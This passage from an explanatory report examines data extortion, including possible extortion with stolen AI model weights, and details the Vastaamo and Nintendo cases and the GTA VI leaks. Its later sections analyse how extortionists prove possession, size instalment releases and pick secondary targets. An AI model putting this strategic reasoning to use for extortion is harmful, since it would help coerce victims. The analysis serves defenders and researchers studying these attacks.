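# Extortion with stolen AI model weights: lessons from the Vastaamo and Nintendo cases

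## What data extortion is and what an AI lab has to lose

Data extortion is demanding payment under threat of publishing stolen data. The attacker copies files from a company, a hospital or a public body, shows that the copies are real, and names a sum for keeping them private. Sometimes the attacker also locks the victim's computers, but often everything keeps working and the victim first learns of the theft from the demand. Victims include Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy provider, in 2020 and Nintendo of America, the US arm of the games company, in June 2026. The companies that build the most capable AI systems also hold files that could be used for extortion, above all the files that contain the models.

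### From locked files to stolen ones

Data extortion grew out of ransomware, which is software that encrypts a victim's files so that nobody can read them without a digital key. The attacker then sells the key to the victim. For a victim without usable backups, buying it may be the only quick way to resume work. Unusually for a crime, the victim can test whether the attacker is able to decrypt the files before paying, by sending one or two of them and seeing whether they come back readable.

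A company that can restore its files from a recent backup has little need for a decryption key, so attackers began copying files before locking them. This let them threaten to publish the copies even if the victim didn't need the key. Combining the two threats is called double extortion. *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite*, by Coveware, a firm that handles such attacks for victims, dates the change to 2020 and 2021, when most attackers still relied mainly on encryption but a growing number also stole data.

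Early in 2021, a group known as CL0P ran an extortion campaign without encryption. It accessed data that more than 100 organisations kept in a file-transfer product made by Accellion, and demanded money from each separately. Coveware counts five such campaigns by the end of 2025. In many of them, the whole attack took place on a supplier's product, outside the victim's network, so the victim found no locked machines and often had no records of its own showing what had been taken.

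Estimates of how common theft without encryption has become depend on whose cases are counted. Infosecurity Magazine's *Extortion-Only Attacks Increase, With Data Theft Dominating Ransomware Claims* reports that the cyber-insurer Resilience found no encryption in 65% of the extortion claims it handled in the second half of 2025, up from 49% in the first half. Coveware, however, saw encryption in 68% of its cases in the last quarter of that year. The two firms serve different clients, and a business whose systems are down has more reason to call in a specialist like Coveware. Their figures for theft are close, at 87% of ransomware claims for Resilience and 94% of incidents for Coveware. Infosecurity Magazine also cites a count of almost 1,500 theft-only incidents in 2025, against 28 in 2024. Much of that jump probably comes from what the compilers treated as one incident, since Coveware describes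 a single CL0P campaign in 2024 that affected several hundred organisations.

The move from locking data to stealing it changed what the victim's money buys. A victim who pays for a decryption key can test it, since, as the Resilience report puts it, "either the key works or it does not". A victim who makes a suppression payment, meaning money paid for a promise to delete stolen data or keep it private, cannot verify that the promise has been kept. Even a genuine recording of someone erasing the files shows only that one copy was deleted. A working key also ends the attacker's hold over the locked files, whereas after a suppression payment the extortionist can still do everything that was possible before. Coveware reports that thieves have kept data they had promised to delete, leaked parts of it, and returned with fresh demands months or years later.

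Coveware nonetheless expects some groups to go back to encryption, because victims have grown less willing to pay for silence. Data extortion survives partly because it costs little to carry out, so a group that can threaten hundreds of organisations at once can tolerate most of them ignoring it.

### The usual sequence

A typical attack runs through six steps, though extortionists skip some and reorder others.

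Data extortion begins with a theft. The extortionist, the person or group making the demand, may not be the one who broke in, because criminals divide the work. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes this division among thieves who resell access to AI models, where some groups specialise in breaking in, then hand the access to others who make money from it. People other than the one the victim is talking to may therefore also hold the data.

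The extortionist then sends a private demand that names the data, the price and a way to reply. Extortionists have a reason to start privately, because they are selling secrecy and a public announcement gives some of it away. They often base the price on what they have read in the victim's files. Resilience therefore advises companies to keep their insurance policies off the main network, so that a thief can't learn what the insurer will cover and set the demand accordingly. Nick Harris of the insurance specialist Assured told Infosecurity Magazine that attackers sometimes claim thefts that never happened in the hope of a fast payment, and he recommends a forensic check of every such claim.

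If the victim stalls or refuses, the extortionist makes the claim public, commonly on a leak site, which is a web page where a group lists its victims. The extortionist also posts a proof sample, a small part of the stolen data that makes the claim believable. Customers, journalists and regulators can then see the claim, and they may press the victim harder than the extortionist could alone.

The extortionist sets a deadline when making the claim or shortly before. The deadline adds pressure because working out which files an intruder copied can take weeks, so a company that has only days must decide whether to pay before it knows what was taken. Coveware cites this uncertainty as one reason so many victims paid in 2021. It reports that in a later campaign many victims worked out their losses themselves and so relied less on the thief's account. Professional negotiators try to extend the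 deadline to give the victim time to identify the data. A company can also make the decision before any attack by adopting, and preferably announcing, a no-payment commitment, which is a policy of refusing suppression payments.

Some extortionists then release all the data at once. Others use instalment release, publishing it in batches to raise the pressure while keeping the rest as leverage.

In the last step, the extortionist demands payment over the same data from a secondary target, meaning someone other than the first victim, such as a patient, customer or supplier. Vastaamo's patients received such demands. CL0P's campaigns in a sense start with this step, because the group takes data through a supplier's product and sends its demands straight to the supplier's customers.

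### What a frontier lab holds

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research institute RAND, defines frontier models as those that, at the time of their development, match or exceed the most advanced existing models, so which companies count as frontier labs changes over time. Such a lab holds at least five kinds of material that an extortionist could use.

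A current AI model consists of an enormous collection of numbers and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with them. The numbers are close to random when training starts. The model makes a prediction, for instance of the next word in a text, and a training procedure measures the error and adjusts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After a vast number of repetitions, the lab saves the final numbers, which are called the model weights. They are the product of all the money spent on data, research and computing, which is why RAND calls them the "crown jewels" of a developer's work.

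Most frontier labs keep the weights of their best models on servers they control. Customers of such a closed model send in text and get text back, without receiving the weights. The developer can therefore refuse requests, watch for abuse, shut an account or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. People can then run the model on their own machines, train it further and pass it on, and the developer cannot recall it. They commonly use this freedom to strip out the developer's restrictions. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 open-weight models labelled as having had their safety filters removed on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models. Publishing stolen weights would turn a closed model into an open-weight one against its developer's will, and everyone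 who obtained the files could run it free of charge and outside the lab's supervision.

Unlike an art thief, someone who steals model weights by copying them leaves the original in place. The lab's service keeps running, customers notice nothing, and the lab itself may not know about the theft until the demand arrives. The lab has lost exclusive possession of the weights, and the thief can't restore that by sending back a file the lab still has.

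Data extortion differs from an attack that locks or destroys the original files. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig described ransomware built to lock the files in which companies store trained models and training data. Mascellino (2026) reports in *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* that Sysdig found no means of copying data out and no leak site; the threat was destruction. Sysdig estimated that a victim would spend between $75,000 and $500,000 per model to repeat the training done since its last clean backup. A recent backup stored elsewhere is a nearly complete defense against that kind of attack, but it gives no protection against a threat to publish stolen data.

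The second holding is source code, the programs with which a lab trains, tests and serves its models. Publishing it would reveal the lab's secret methods to competitors and let attackers search the code for flaws. Skilled outsiders can reach this code. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) describes how researchers from the firm Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's private code in September as part of security testing.

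The third is training and evaluation data. Publication would let rivals reuse datasets that the lab paid to assemble, and could expose personal or copyrighted material in them. It would also spoil the lab's tests, because a model trained on the answers can score well without having the ability being tested.

The fourth thing a lab has to lose is the confidentiality of user conversations. Publishing them would expose what people typed believing that no stranger would read it, and the harm would depend heavily on whether readers could tell who had typed it. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that intruders reached chat transcripts from a small fraction of the customers of Notion, a maker of workplace software, through one of its AI suppliers, and that most of the transcripts were unattributable. A lab's own logs might offer less protection because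 they are tied to accounts and payment details.

Finally, an AI lab could lose its records of staff and contractors, including the outside workers who write and grade training examples. Publishing the records would expose these people to fraud and harassment. Extortionists could also use home addresses for swatting, which means making a false emergency call to send armed police to someone's home. Coveware warns of this tactic against executives whose companies have begun negotiating with their extortionists.

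An extortionist who holds conversations or personnel files therefore has thousands or millions of secondary targets. One who holds model weights has few, perhaps only investors and business partners, but other people might want to buy the weights.

### Whether anyone has held frontier weights for ransom

As of 5 December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of anyone stealing a frontier lab's weights and demanding money for not publishing them. The closest event in the preceding weeks' news was a pair of October breaches at Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses and is not a frontier lab. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that intruders reached some customers' "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". Fireworks blamed a cybercriminal group for the first breach, but neither that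 report nor Greig's mentions a ransom demand.

Chinese companies have been accused of extracting the abilities of American models through distillation, which Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, describes as capturing a model's outputs and training a different model on them. Distillation doesn't give the imitator the original model's weights, so it has no file to threaten the developer with.

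The lack of a known case is weaker evidence than it would be for most crimes, because a victim who pays for silence has strong reason to stay silent too, and a successful extortion could leave no public trace. A more ordinary explanation is that most of those who could steal frontier weights are not extortionists. Security assessments place OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third of five levels on a RAND scale for protecting weights, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Mehta in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. Defences at that level may stop criminals but not a capable state, which would probably prefer to use stolen weights quietly. Insiders fit this explanation less well. Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that its security was not sufficient against sophisticated insider threats, and an aggrieved employee with a copy of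 the weights could want money as much as an outside criminal does.

Nobody can say from direct experience how extortion with stolen model weights would unfold or whether paying would help. The answer has to come from thefts of other kinds of data, including Vastaamo's and Nintendo's, and from reasoning about how model weights differ from patient files or company documents.

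## What happened at Vastaamo and Nintendo

The Vastaamo case is unusually well documented because the extortionist made a mistake that led police to his servers. The fullest account is Länsi-Uudenmaan käräjäoikeus' *Tuomio R 23/3965* (2024), the 85-page judgment in which a Finnish district court convicted a hacker named Aleksanteri Kivimäki. He has always denied the crimes, but his conviction is now final. Nothing comparable exists for Nintendo. Outsiders know about that case mostly from the extortionists' own posts and one short company statement, so much of the story remains unproven.

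### Vastaamo: the theft and the demand

Vastaamo opened in 2008 and provided psychotherapy throughout Finland. Some patients paid privately, while public bodies or insurers paid for others. Almost 50,000 customers made about 600,000 visits over the company's lifetime. Its therapists typed their notes into a database the company had built itself. Some recorded only that a visit had taken place, while others described the patient's condition and treatment plan in detail. The patients included children and people with suicidal thoughts.

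The district court found that from November 2017 until March 2019, anyone who came across the database on the internet could open it without a password. On 26 November 2018, an outsider connected to it for just under four minutes, long enough to copy all of it.

In March 2019, an attacker deleted the entire database and left a ransom message, according to *From GDPR Compliance Failure to Criminal Offence* (Hård af Segerstad, 2026). Vastaamo did not report this to Finland's data protection ombudsman, although EU law required it to. Prosecutors charged Kivimäki only with the 2018 intrusion. The deletion was hard to miss, but the 2018 copying had left everything in place, and according to the district court Vastaamo did not learn of it until September 2020, 22 months later.

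Vastaamo learned of the theft from the extortionist, who emailed the chief executive, Ville Tapio, and two of the company's system architects on 28 September to say that he had a copy of the patient database. He wrote again the next day. When the company answered on 30 September, he demanded 40 bitcoin in exchange for not publishing the records. The district court valued this at about 366,000 euros, whereas Krebs on Security's *Hacker Charged With Extorting Online Psychotherapy Service* (2022) gives about 450,000. The demand stayed at 40 bitcoin, but the price of bitcoin rose during October, and the extortionist himself was quoting the higher figure by the time he went public.

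Vastaamo refused to pay and went to the police the same day. Officers of the National Bureau of Investigation took over the correspondence in the company's name. On 7 October the extortionist sent them the tables of the database, instructions for buying bitcoin, and several patients' records, which matched the company's own. To see where the money would go, the police then sent 0.1 bitcoin, worth roughly 900 euros, to the address he had given. Their analyst followed it into monero, a cryptocurrency designed to hide transactions, and back out again. The court held it very probable that the money had ended up in Kivimäki's bank account. An expert for the defence praised much of the tracing but thought its final result uncertain.

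On 14 October the extortionist demanded payment within 24 hours. He then waited another week before carrying out his threat, so the private stage lasted three weeks.

### The daily releases and the accident

On 21 October, under the name ransom_man, he announced on a Finnish discussion board that he had Vastaamo's patient database. The board was on Tor, a network that hides who runs a site and who visits it. He set up his own Tor site, posted the records of 100 patients there, and promised another 100 every day until the company gave in. Krebs on Security quotes him as saying the releases would "provide further incentive for the company to continue communicating with us".

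He also argued that the price was fair because it came to less than 10 euros per patient and was a small fraction of Vastaamo's yearly revenue of around 20 million euros. The price per patient would be that low only if there were more than 45,000 patients. The Record's *Hacker Directly Targets Patients Following a Data Breach* reported at the time that he claimed to have 40,000 records beyond those he had posted. The stolen database covered about 33,000 people, which makes the price closer to 14 euros each. An extortionist who does have stolen data may still exaggerate how much he has.

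Vastaamo had trouble describing the theft too. It first told the public that records entered after November 2018 were safe and then said intruders might have broken in a second time before March 2019.

The second batch of 100 followed on 22 October. Meanwhile the extortionist looked for patients whose records would attract attention. According to the command history police recovered from his server, he searched the files for fragments of the Finnish words for politics, member of parliament, police and famous. He then posted the email addresses of police officers he had found in the database and the home address of Vastaamo's chief executive.

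The schedule broke down on its third day. The extortionist had set his server to package and publish each batch automatically, but at 02:00 UTC on 23 October it packaged the whole home folder of the administrator's account instead. The folder held the complete patient database, text files he had made for individual patients, and a record of commands he had typed. The archive filled the server's disk within about two minutes, and the site had stopped responding by 03:41.

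The extortionist logged in about ten hours after the upload and found out what had happened. He deleted the archive, checked how many people had downloaded it, and put 300 patients' records back online, the total he would have reached after three daily batches. Krebs on Security reports that he commented on the mistake with a "whoops".

He therefore uploaded the entire database by accident, about 38 hours before he first wrote to patients. Krebs on Security (2023) reports that the full release came after patients had refused to pay, but the server and email logs in the court record contradict this.

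How much of the archive other people obtained is harder to establish. Police downloaded about 1.2 gigabytes in 85 minutes, and a cybersecurity company about 2.1 gigabytes in 58 minutes. Both got some patient data, evidently from the text files. But the complete database was so far into the archive that a downloader would have needed twice the company's speed just to reach the start of the database before the site went down. A Tor expert testified that both speeds were already good for that network. The district court concluded that very probably only the extortionist had held the complete database.

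Krebs on Security gives a bleaker account, in which several people downloaded the archive and someone later turned all of it into a searchable site on the dark web. This conflicts less with the court's account than it seems to, because the court was considering whether a stranger could have sent the later emails to patients, which required the database itself. Someone with only the text files might still have been able to build a searchable site, or the extortionist could have released the data again. Vastaamo itself said that patient data was still leaking online in January 2021, according to The Nomad Today.

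### The emails to patients

On Saturday 24 October the extortionist turned to the patients, emailing demands to 27,966 addresses over about five and a half hours. He threatened to publish each recipient's records unless they paid 200 euros in bitcoin within 24 hours or 500 euros within three days. The Record gave 48 hours for the larger sum, which matches the court's account if that period began after the first 24 hours. Each email had its own bitcoin address and included the patient's name and national identity number as proof. He blamed Vastaamo's managers, who he said had "refused to take responsibility for their own mistakes".

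A few of the addresses belonged to patients for whom the extortionist had made no text file because they shared a name with another patient. The sender must therefore have used the complete database, which is one reason the court concluded that the same person had extorted the company and its patients.

The emails frightened people whom Vastaamo had been treating for anxiety and depression. One woman told The Record that she felt as if someone had "gone through my brain". Another former patient, who was a minor when he was in therapy, spent about four hours that Saturday warning authorities and companies that a thief had his identity number. So many people visited the police website for reporting such crimes that it crashed that night.

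Twenty patients paid the extortionist, who collected at most 10,000 euros from them and perhaps as little as 4,000. He had first demanded 366,000 euros from the company. Krebs on Security, which reports a "handful" of payers, plausibly suggests that the threat weakened once people heard that the whole database was already online. Patients also had other reasons not to pay. Police had advised against it, some patients objected on principle, and buying bitcoin within a day is difficult for anyone who has never done it. The court record does not distinguish between these reasons.

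Reports of the case give several different totals, mostly because they count different things:

- Almost 50,000 people were customers of Vastaamo at some point.
- About 33,000 were in the database when the intruder copied it. The courts hold Kivimäki responsible for publishing the data of all of them, whether or not anyone downloaded it.
- The extortionist reached 27,966 email addresses. The remaining 5,000 or so patients presumably had no working address on file.
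- Some 22,000 people had reported demands to the police by late 2022, according to Krebs on Security. The later figure is about 24,000, which SecurityWeek's *Finnish Hacker Gets Prison for Accessing Thousands of Psychotherapy Records* gives as the number of criminal complaints.
- Prosecutors charged Kivimäki with 20,745 attempts to extort patients, 20 completed extortions and 9,231 counts of spreading private information. The Guardian Nigeria's *Six year jail term for hacking of Finnish health records* puts the number of plaintiffs at more than 21,000, the most in any Finnish criminal case.

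### What became of Vastaamo, Tapio and Kivimäki

Vastaamo removed Tapio as chief executive in October 2020 and accused him of concealing a breach for more than a year and a half. The company went into liquidation on 28 January 2021, and a Helsinki court declared it bankrupt on 15 February. In December 2021, the authorities fined it for data protection violations (Dissent, 2022, *Administrative fine imposed on psychotherapy centre Vastaamo for data protection violations*). According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Finland*, the bankrupt company was unlikely to pay the fine, and victims were unlikely to receive much compensation.

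Vastaamo's bankruptcy is weak evidence of how much refusing to pay an extortionist harms a company. Vastaamo had left therapy notes open to the internet for almost 16 months and had failed to report an attack. Either fact could have ruined a psychotherapy company once it came out, and paying would not have guaranteed that it stayed secret.

Prosecutors charged Tapio personally, and in April 2023 a district court gave him a three-month suspended sentence for failing to encrypt patient data or pseudonymise it, which means separating it from patients' names (*Hacked therapy centre's ex-CEO gets 3-month suspended sentence*, 2023). The Helsinki Court of Appeal acquitted him on 18 December 2025. According to Hård af Segerstad, the court reasoned that the EU's data protection regulation requires "appropriate" security and mentions encryption and pseudonymisation only as examples, and that no Finnish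 health law of the time required either. The judges found faults in the company's firewall and its handling of administrator passwords, but held that a criminal conviction requires the breach of a clearly defined duty. They also ruled that failing to notify the regulator falls outside the offence he was charged with. The parties had until 16 February 2026 to seek leave to appeal.

The case against Kivimäki began with the accidental upload. Police learned from the home folder which key the extortionist used to log in and an internet address he had connected from. They traced one of his servers and had it unplugged on 23 October, the day of the upload. He wiped another before they could seize it, but German police later seized a machine that held a backup. The district court convicted him on the combined evidence, stressing that no single piece proved his guilt.

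In February 2023, French police arrested Kivimäki near Paris, where he was living under a false identity. The district court sentenced him in April 2024 to six years and three months in prison. The Helsinki Court of Appeal released him during his appeal in September 2025, partly because he had already spent so long in custody, according to The Record's *Hacker convicted of extorting 20,000 psychotherapy victims walks free during appeal*. On 26 February 2026 the same court upheld all the convictions and, as MTV Uutiset reported, raised the sentence to six years and 11 months. The judges thought the crimes would normally deserve the maximum of seven years, but took off a month because he had agreed compensation with some of the victims.

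The Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal on 13 July 2026, which made the sentence final. Kaleva's *Aleksanteri Kivimäki on etsintäkuulutettu* (2026) reported the same day that police had issued a wanted notice for Kivimäki. His lawyer believed he had left Finland, according to The Record's *Finland issues wanted notice for hacker behind massive psychotherapy data breach*.

He may not have acted alone. During the appeal, prosecutors charged a man living in Estonia with aiding the attempted extortion of the company. They say he used the group of servers behind the break-in, MTV Uutiset reported.

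### Nintendo of America, June 2026

ShadowByt3$, which calls itself an "extortion as a service group", appeared in October 2025. On 12 June 2026 it said on its website that it had 859 megabytes of private data about Nintendo's employees and wanted 2 million dollars. According to Kotaku (2026), the group gave Nintendo 48 hours to make contact and offered one more day to think if it did. The group included a link to a file-storage service as proof. Neither side has mentioned an earlier private approach like the one Vastaamo's extortionist made.

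The data came from TinyPulse, a service that companies use to survey staff and let them raise concerns. TinyPulse belongs to WebMD Health Services, and Nintendo of America was one of its customers. Cyber Daily's *Nintendo confirms third-party data incident, staff data stolen* (2026) describes the surveys as anonymous. Publishing the answers might embarrass Nintendo, but it could also reveal to managers which employees had complained.

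The group may have accidentally leaked the files almost immediately. A user on X posted screenshots of what looked like staff messages, including worries about Nintendo of America's push to use Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot. The user claimed to have downloaded everything because the group had forgotten to blur the download link in one of its proof screenshots, and said this made the ransom "worthless basically". Kotaku could not verify the claim because the link had stopped working. A post about the Copilot messages is dated 15 June, before the group's last deadline, which is consistent with the claim but doesn't prove it.

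On 14 June the group changed its target from Nintendo to TinyPulse. In a post that DeXpose's *Shadowbyt3$ Targets Nintendo via TinyPulse* (2026) reproduces, it wrote that Nintendo had decided not to pay and that TinyPulse had until 16 June to get in touch, or the group would leak everything, including employees' private messages. As further proof it published a file tree, a list of the names of the stolen files and folders. It also conceded that the breach affected only "a small amount of employees", even though it was asking for 2 million dollars.

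Nintendo of America responded with a short statement, which Nintendo Life printed in full on 16 June in *Hacker Group Steals Nintendo Employee Data, Posts $2 Million Ransom* (2026). The company confirmed an "issue involving TinyPulse" and said the data was limited to internal survey content from a small subset of employees, most of it several years old. It said its own systems were intact and that "no personal customer or financial data" had been accessed. It did not mention the ransom or say whether it had talked to the group.

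The group's claims go much further. It listed staff names and email addresses, private messages, bank statements, personnel reports and W-9 tax forms from a period of about ten years. The bank statements are hard to reconcile with Nintendo's denial, unless the company meant only customers' financial data. The tax forms may be less alarming than they sound, because in the United States contractors and suppliers, not employees, use a W-9 to give their tax number to whoever pays them. The form also has a box for an employer identification number, which belongs to a business. The group may have misread that box when it said it had found "employee IDs" on the forms.

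Outside checks have established little about the data. Hackread's *Nintendo America Employee Data Exposed After Shadowbyt3$ Targets TinyPulse* (2026) reports that experts matched several names in the published samples to current Nintendo of America employees. IBTimes UK's *Hacker Threatens to Leak Decade of Nintendo's Internal Data* (2026) mentions similar matches but still calls the data unverified. The matches make it more likely that the files are real, but they provide little evidence about whether the files include bank statements.

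It is also unclear whether ShadowByt3$ published all 859 megabytes. According to Hackread, the deadline of 16 June passed without a payment and the group began posting samples. Cyber Daily reported on 19 June that the group had posted a link to what it said were conversations and direct messages between employees, and had announced that there would be more victims. SOCRadar's *Ransomware Intelligence* (2026), a service that tracks such groups, gives the status of the 14 June listing as "Data Leaked", but the entry is named after the file tree, so the label may refer only to that list.

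### The two cases compared

| | Vastaamo | Nintendo of America |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Therapy records and identity numbers of about 33,000 patients | 859 MB from TinyPulse, according to the group; Nintendo confirms only survey content from a small subset of staff |
| Demand | 40 bitcoin, worth 366,000 euros at first and about 450,000 three weeks later | 2 million dollars |
| Timetable | Private demand on 30 September 2020; 100 records a day from 21 October; accidental upload of everything on 23 October | Public demand on 12 June 2026 with 48 hours to respond; new deadline of 16 June for TinyPulse |
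| Secondary target | Patients, at 200 or 500 euros each; 20 paid | TinyPulse, the supplier that held the data |
| Response | Refused to pay and called the police, who took over the correspondence | Did not pay, according to the group; issued a statement playing down the theft |
| Outcome | Patient data online, company bankrupt, extortionist convicted | Samples and some alleged staff messages online; full release unconfirmed |

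Vastaamo is a full case of instalment release, with equal batches on a fixed schedule, although only two came out as planned. ShadowByt3$ used a sample, a deadline and a change of target. It released material in several steps but never announced a series, and its posts after 14 June look more like the aftermath of a failed demand than an attempt to raise pressure gradually.

The extortionists also chose different secondary targets. Vastaamo's patients had far more to fear from publication than its managers did, but each could pay only a little, so the extortionist needed thousands of them to pay. TinyPulse was a single company with its own reason to want the theft kept quiet, since other customers might leave if they learned that it had lost Nintendo's data. But ShadowByt3$ turned to TinyPulse in public, which had already told those customers about the theft.

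In each case the extortionists seem to have lost control of the data while they were still demanding money to keep it secret. Server logs prove the accident in the Vastaamo case, but the only evidence in the Nintendo case is one X user's claim. File size may have affected how much strangers could download. The Vastaamo archive was so large and Tor so slow that strangers probably did not get the complete database, whereas 859 megabytes would take less than 25 minutes to download at the speed the cybersecurity company achieved.

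An extortionist who has lost control of the data can no longer guarantee its secrecy, even if he means to keep his word. On 23 October, Vastaamo's extortionist checked how many people had downloaded the archive, but he could not know what they had saved. The next day he offered to delete patients' records, and the patients were even less able than he was to judge whether anyone else had copies. The finding that probably nobody else had the complete database came three and a half years later, after police had analysed the server logs. Anyone deciding whether to pay, including an AI lab, would therefore have to consider the extortionist's competence as well as his honesty.

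Neither case shows what paying would have achieved, because Vastaamo refused and, as far as outsiders can tell, so did Nintendo and TinyPulse. If Vastaamo had sent the 40 bitcoin on 30 September, the extortionist might have kept quiet, and the automatic release that exposed everything would never have run. He might also have taken the money and written to the patients anyway, since he would still have had their addresses. ShadowByt3$ promises to delete the data of victims who pay and never to contact them again, but the Nintendo case did not test that promise. The two cases also don't show what usually follows a refusal, because Vastaamo went bankrupt while Nintendo was apparently little harmed.

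## Why extortionists prove their claim and publish in instalments

An extortionist has to convince the victim that he has the data and that he will publish it if nobody pays. The victim has good reason to doubt both, because anyone can claim a theft, and publishing the data earns the extortionist nothing and leaves him with nothing to sell. A proof sample is evidence that he has the data. Publishing in instalments shows that he is willing to carry out the threat, and he keeps most of his leverage if the batches are small.

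### Proving possession

In double extortion, the victim often doesn't know what the attacker copied, and the attacker doesn't know how much the victim would pay to keep it private. Tom Meurs, Edward Cartwright and Anna Cartwright modelled this as a signalling game, in which one side acts on private information and the other draws conclusions from the act. *Ransomware Negotiation* (2025) discusses several such models and notes that demands can rise when there are signs that the data is valuable. *Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation* (2021) found that a model of ransomware negotiations matches real attackers' behaviour only if the players have imperfect information.

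An attacker who has locked a company's files can claim to have copied them too, whether or not he did. *Deception in double extortion ransomware attacks* (Meurs, Edward Cartwright and colleagues, 2024) analyses how profitable and credible this bluff is. Bluffing also reduces what companies will pay attackers who are telling the truth. Suppose a company would pay up to 100,000 euros to keep its data private, but thinks that only 60% of such claims are true. If it weighs the loss by its probability, it will pay at most 60,000 euros to an attacker who offers no proof. An attacker who really has the data can therefore raise the price by proving it.

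An extortionist gives up very little by sending the victim proof privately, because the victim already has the files. Vastaamo's extortionist did this two weeks before he published anything.

A sample proves only that the extortionist has the data in it, and the extortionist usually chooses what to send. Someone who copied a single folder can pick its most alarming documents and imply that they have thousands more. Vastaamo's extortionist had the complete database and still exaggerated its size. A list of file names, like the one ShadowByt3$ posted in the Nintendo case, covers more of the alleged theft but doesn't show that the thief has the files' contents.

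A victim can get better evidence by choosing the sample. If it names 20 patients at random and the extortionist produces all 20 records, he probably has most of the database. Someone holding 80% of the records would pass that test about once in 87 attempts. But by asking, the victim shows that it takes the extortionist seriously, and he may raise his price.

### Why small batches work

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that large threats are hard to believe because the person making one would prefer not to carry it out when the time comes. One remedy he described is to divide the threat into a series of smaller ones. Carrying out the first few does the threatener little harm and shows that he will carry out the rest. The first few are also easier to believe, because he has an obvious reason to carry them out as a lesson.

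Schelling's example was foreign aid. A government that threatens to end all its aid if the recipient misuses the money may not be believed, because ending it would hurt both sides. A threat to cut the aid a little after each misuse is more believable.

An established extortion group has another reason to publish what it stole, because future victims may look at what happened to those who refused to pay. Someone working under a new name has no record of carrying out threats and has to build one with his current victim.

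A simple model shows how much leverage the early batches use up. Let L be the total harm the victim expects if all the data comes out. Suppose the extortionist divides the data into n equal batches, and the harm adds up record by record. After he has published k batches, the harm still to come is:

(1 − k/n)L

Only this remaining harm gives the victim a reason to pay. If the victim thinks the extortionist will publish the rest with probability p, the pressure to pay is p(1 − k/n)L. Each new batch reduces the remaining harm but raises p, so it helps the extortionist as long as the rise in p more than offsets the reduction in harm.

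Vastaamo's database covered about 33,000 people. At 100 records a day, the extortionist could have kept publishing for 330 days, until mid-September 2021. By publishing 300 records in the first three days, he gave up 0.9% of the database, or about 4,100 euros of a demand by then worth 450,000 euros. If the victim had initially put the chance of full publication at 50%, raising that estimate to only about 50.5% would have made up for the loss.

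Batch size matters a great deal. The table compares the 330 batches in the Vastaamo case with a release of the same data in three batches of 11,000 records. It assumes that the victim at first thinks the rest of the data is as likely to be published as not, and that each batch doubles those odds.

| Batches already out | Victim's belief that the rest will follow | Pressure, 330 batches | Pressure, 3 batches |
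|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% of L | 50% of L |
| 1 | 67% | 66% of L | 44% of L |
| 2 | 80% | 80% of L | 27% of L |
| 3 | 89% | 88% of L | nothing |

With three batches, the pressure falls from the start, because each release reduces what the victim has left to protect by more than it strengthens their belief that the releases will continue. With 330 batches, the pressure peaks after the eighth, at 97% of L. It then declines slowly, because the victim is already almost certain that the releases will continue, and further batches only reduce what is left to protect. The doubling is an assumption, and if belief grew more slowly, the peak would be lower and come later. But in any version, the extortionist gains most from the first few batches and does best to keep them small.

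The model leaves out whether paying would stop the releases. Publishing in instalments doesn't reassure the victim about this, so a victim that is certain the next batch is coming can still refuse to pay because it doesn't expect the extortionist to keep his word.

### Where the method breaks down

A company loses trust as soon as customers learn of the theft, so most of that harm comes with the first public batch rather than building up record by record. If half of L comes from the news itself, publishing the first 100 records cuts the remaining stake to just under half of L. The company would then have to find the threat twice as credible to feel the same pressure.

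Paying an extortionist can't reverse harm already done, so that harm is no reason to pay. After 21 October 2020, the theft of Vastaamo's records was public knowledge in Finland. The further harm that the company could still hope to prevent would fall mostly on its patients. This may be one reason the extortionist wrote to the patients on 24 October, although the accidental upload had also disrupted his plan.

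Small batches also weaken deadlines. Each day of delay at Vastaamo exposed another 100 people. This was terrible for them, but they were only 0.3% of the patients at risk, so the company was never forced to decide on any particular day. An extortionist can add urgency by making each batch larger or more damaging than the last, and the one at Vastaamo did look for prominent patients. But he then has to choose between publishing the most harmful records to attract attention and holding them back as leverage.

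A long series of public releases also gives the police and the victim's lawyers time to act, and with each release the extortionist risks another mistake like the accidental upload of Vastaamo's database.

Schelling also analysed threats that work because the threatener does not fully control the outcome. Two countries in a crisis may each fear that it will slide into a war neither wants, and that fear can make one of them give way. Such a danger puts pressure on the other side only if that side knows about it in advance and can end it by giving in. The accidental upload in the Vastaamo case met neither condition, because the company had no warning that the release system might fail, and no payment afterwards could have removed the copies strangers had already made.

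### The Grand Theft Auto VI leaks

The 2026 leaks of the video game Grand Theft Auto VI show that instalments can make money even if the victim never pays. In the third week of August, someone using the name Cyberleek began publishing stolen gameplay footage almost every day. Rockstar Games, the game's developer, and its parent company, Take-Two, were about to show the game in a Netflix programme and planned to release it in November. Kapko (2026) reports in *The GTA VI leaks are breaking the internet* that industry analysts expected sales of 3.3 to 5.2 billion dollars by the end of launch week. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official, told him that for a studio so close to launch "the crown jewel is the surprise".

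Outsiders could not tell whether Cyberleek was one person or several, or whether the files came from a hacker or an employee. Zach Edwards, a researcher at the security company Infoblox, thought Take-Two was handling the case like an insider investigation.

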